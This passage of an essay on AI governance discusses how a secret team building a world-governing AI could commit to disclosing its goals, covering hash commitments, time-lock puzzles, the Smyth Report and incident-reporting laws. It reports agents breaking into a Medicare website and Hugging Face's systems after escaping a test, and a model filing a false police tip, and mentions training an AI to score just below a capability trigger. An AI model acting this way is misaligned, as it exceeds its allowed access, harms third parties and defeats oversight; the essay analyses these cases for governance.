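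The commitment is *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about *D* from *c*. It is *binding* if the team cannot find a different document and a random number that together give the same *c*. The random number is needed for hiding. Without it, someone who guessed that the document was one of a thousand likely drafts could hash them all and look for a match.

SHA-256, a common hash function, produces strings of 256 binary digits. The team would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find two inputs with the same hash by trial and error. This would take about ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

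That figure assumes that nobody knows a shortcut. In 2004 Chinese cryptographers demonstrated one for MD5, a hash function then in wide use. The 500-person team might find the next one itself, because an AI able to govern the world would presumably be very good at mathematics. Outsiders would then be relying on a hash function that only the team could break.

If the hash function is sound, outsiders who see the document later can tell that it existed when the team published the hash and that nobody has changed it since. The leaders could not rewrite the AI's goals after a quarrel with a government and pretend that the new text was the original.

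The hash does not show that the team trained its AI on the document. The team could write a fair document, publish its hash, and train the AI on something else. To make this harder, the team could also hash its training data and records during training, so that inspectors could tell later whether anyone had rewritten them. But this would help only if the records were accurate when they were made.

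The hash also doesn't show that the document is the only one. The team could write eight goal documents, publish their hashes under different names, and later reveal whichever document suited it best. By Yudkowsky's measure, a choice among eight gives the team three bits of influence, nearly twice the 1.6 bits he would have allowed CEV's programmers. Outsiders could prevent this by counting only hashes the team had published under its own name, but then the project would have to announce that it exists.

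A commitment also does not force the team to reveal anything. The team could divide the document among five trustees so that any three of them could reconstruct it, and tell them to publish it on a certain date. Two dishonest trustees could then neither leak the document early nor block its release. Another method is to lock the document in a puzzle that takes years of computing to solve, but the team can only guess how long the delay will be. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set a puzzle that he expected to take 35 years. A Belgian programmer solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

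### The Smyth Report

The United States government planned a disclosure of this kind for the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth write an official history. Smyth began it in 1944, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. According to the Nuclear Museum, the government released it to the public on 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

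Smyth described the procedure in a recollection published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency. He first wrote a very complete draft. Officials then gave him criteria for what to include, as orders, and the physicist Richard Tolman, an adviser to Groves, checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph. President Truman made the final decision after the bombs had fallen, on the advice of Groves, the Secretary of War and others. Everyone who decided what to disclose worked for the government whose secret it was, although the written criteria gave Tolman a firmer standard than his own preferences.

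The report explained a lot of physics, much of which scientists already knew. It left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, and did not describe implosion, the method that set off the Nagasaki bomb. Many readers concluded that physicists had built the bomb almost by themselves. The 500-person team could mislead people in the same way, without writing anything false, if it published only the parts of its work that were safe to publish.

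*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) describes the Smyth Report as a delicate game between openness and secrecy. Wellerstein has written elsewhere that the scientists wanted the report because they thought Americans needed the facts to be good citizens of a democracy, while the army wanted it to set the limits of what people could say. After August 1945, people who had worked on the bomb could discuss what was in the report but had to keep quiet about the rest.

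The Soviet Union soon translated the Smyth Report and printed it openly. Groves insisted that it gave away nothing important, while some scientists close to the project thought it gave away a great deal. Historians generally agree that it helped the Soviet bomb project, but they can't easily separate its effect from that of spying. Soviet intelligence already had details of the bomb's design from Fuchs, but only a few people could see the stolen papers, while any Soviet engineer could read the report and learn which ways of making bomb material had worked. In a later edition, the American censors also removed a sentence about an unexpected effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors, so anyone who compared the two editions could see that they considered it important.

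The report came too late for citizens to influence the decision to use the bomb, but they could still influence what happened next. In 1946, after months of public debate, Congress took control of atomic energy away from the army and gave it to a civilian commission. If the 500-person team published an equally informative history the week after launching its AI, Congress might no longer have the power to respond.

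### Who controls the delay

People who find flaws in software have dealt with a similar problem. If they publish a flaw at once, criminals can use it before the software's maker has repaired it, but if they tell only the maker, the repair may be put off for years. Many therefore tell the maker privately and set a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days and then publishes whether or not a repair is ready. The deadline works because the people who set it have no embarrassing secret to protect, and the maker cannot extend it. The 500-person team, by contrast, would control both its secret and the timetable for revealing it.

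Two incidents in 2026 show what can happen when an AI developer controls the timing of disclosure. In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read some non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible for the website until 10 September.

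Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. OpenAI conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, and it apologized for its handling of the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its reason was respectable, since early accounts are often wrong. But a developer can nearly always find more to investigate, so without a deadline this reason could justify almost any delay.

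In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reported that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective wasted time on it, but the police called the delay "unacceptable". Two days later, Anthropic published the case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

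According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The table applies the 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit to the two cases, counting from discovery.

| Incident | Time before the developer noticed | Time from noticing to telling those affected | Within 15 days? | Within 72 hours? |
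|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare website | up to 55 days | at least 29 days | No | No |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | Yes | No |

In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer had noticed anything, and neither deadline would have shortened that part. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported in September happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a developer a small reason not to look for incidents.

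The deadlines also apply only to incidents that the law counts as critical. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that in the most serious case of the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, but California did not think the case met its threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed. The 500-person team might never face a deadline, because an AI that worked exactly as intended would produce no incident to report.

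The Australian documents also show how long a developer's warning can take to reach a country's leaders. OpenAI's email arrived in an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw after five days, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach after nine. If the team gave a government a week's notice of its launch through a similar channel, the AI could be in charge before the head of government knew it existed.

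### Dates and triggers

A team could promise to disclose its project on a fixed date or when a certain event happens. Everyone can see when a date has passed, but the date stays the same if the work speeds up. Suppose the team expects to launch in 24 months and promises to reveal everything after 18, which would give outsiders six months' notice. If its AI speeds up the research and the work takes half as long, the team will launch after 12 months, six months before the promised disclosure.

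A *trigger* is an event that obliges the team to disclose, such as an AI reaching an agreed score on a test of its abilities. Kokotajlo, for example, proposes that companies publish their best results after such a score. If progress speeds up, the trigger comes sooner too. But outsiders can't see it happen. The team could postpone the test, choose one that its AI does badly on, or train the AI to score just below the threshold. Anthropic itself judged whether it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and a less scrupulous company could have judged differently. The safest promise would require disclosure on a set date or at the trigger, whichever came first.

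The team would also have a strong motive to break either kind of promise when the time came. It might sincerely promise to disclose when its AI reached some level of ability, because that level seemed far off. Once the AI reached it, the team would have a lead to protect and a launch to prepare. Even if the team had deposited a billion dollars that it would forfeit by staying silent, the money would matter little compared with the launch.

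Somebody would also have to notice the broken promise. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules for AI developers, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, but it can't apply them to a project it doesn't know about. A hidden team's own employees are the people most likely to know that a date or a trigger has passed. Under Grimes's model, they would probably keep quiet for the last six months. They might be more willing to talk if they knew their leaders had broken a public promise, but the law does not always protect them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version of New York's law kept the 72-hour rule but dropped whistleblower protections.

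Governments could instead use a trigger they can observe, such as the amount of computing power a company has. A law could require every company above a certain limit to admit inspectors and to state under oath whether it is preparing an AI to govern. The 500-person team works inside a company that would already be far above any such limit, so inspectors would come even if they had never heard of the project. They might not find it, but the company could no longer keep its secret by saying nothing. Someone would have to sign a false statement, and courts could still send that person to prison until the launch.
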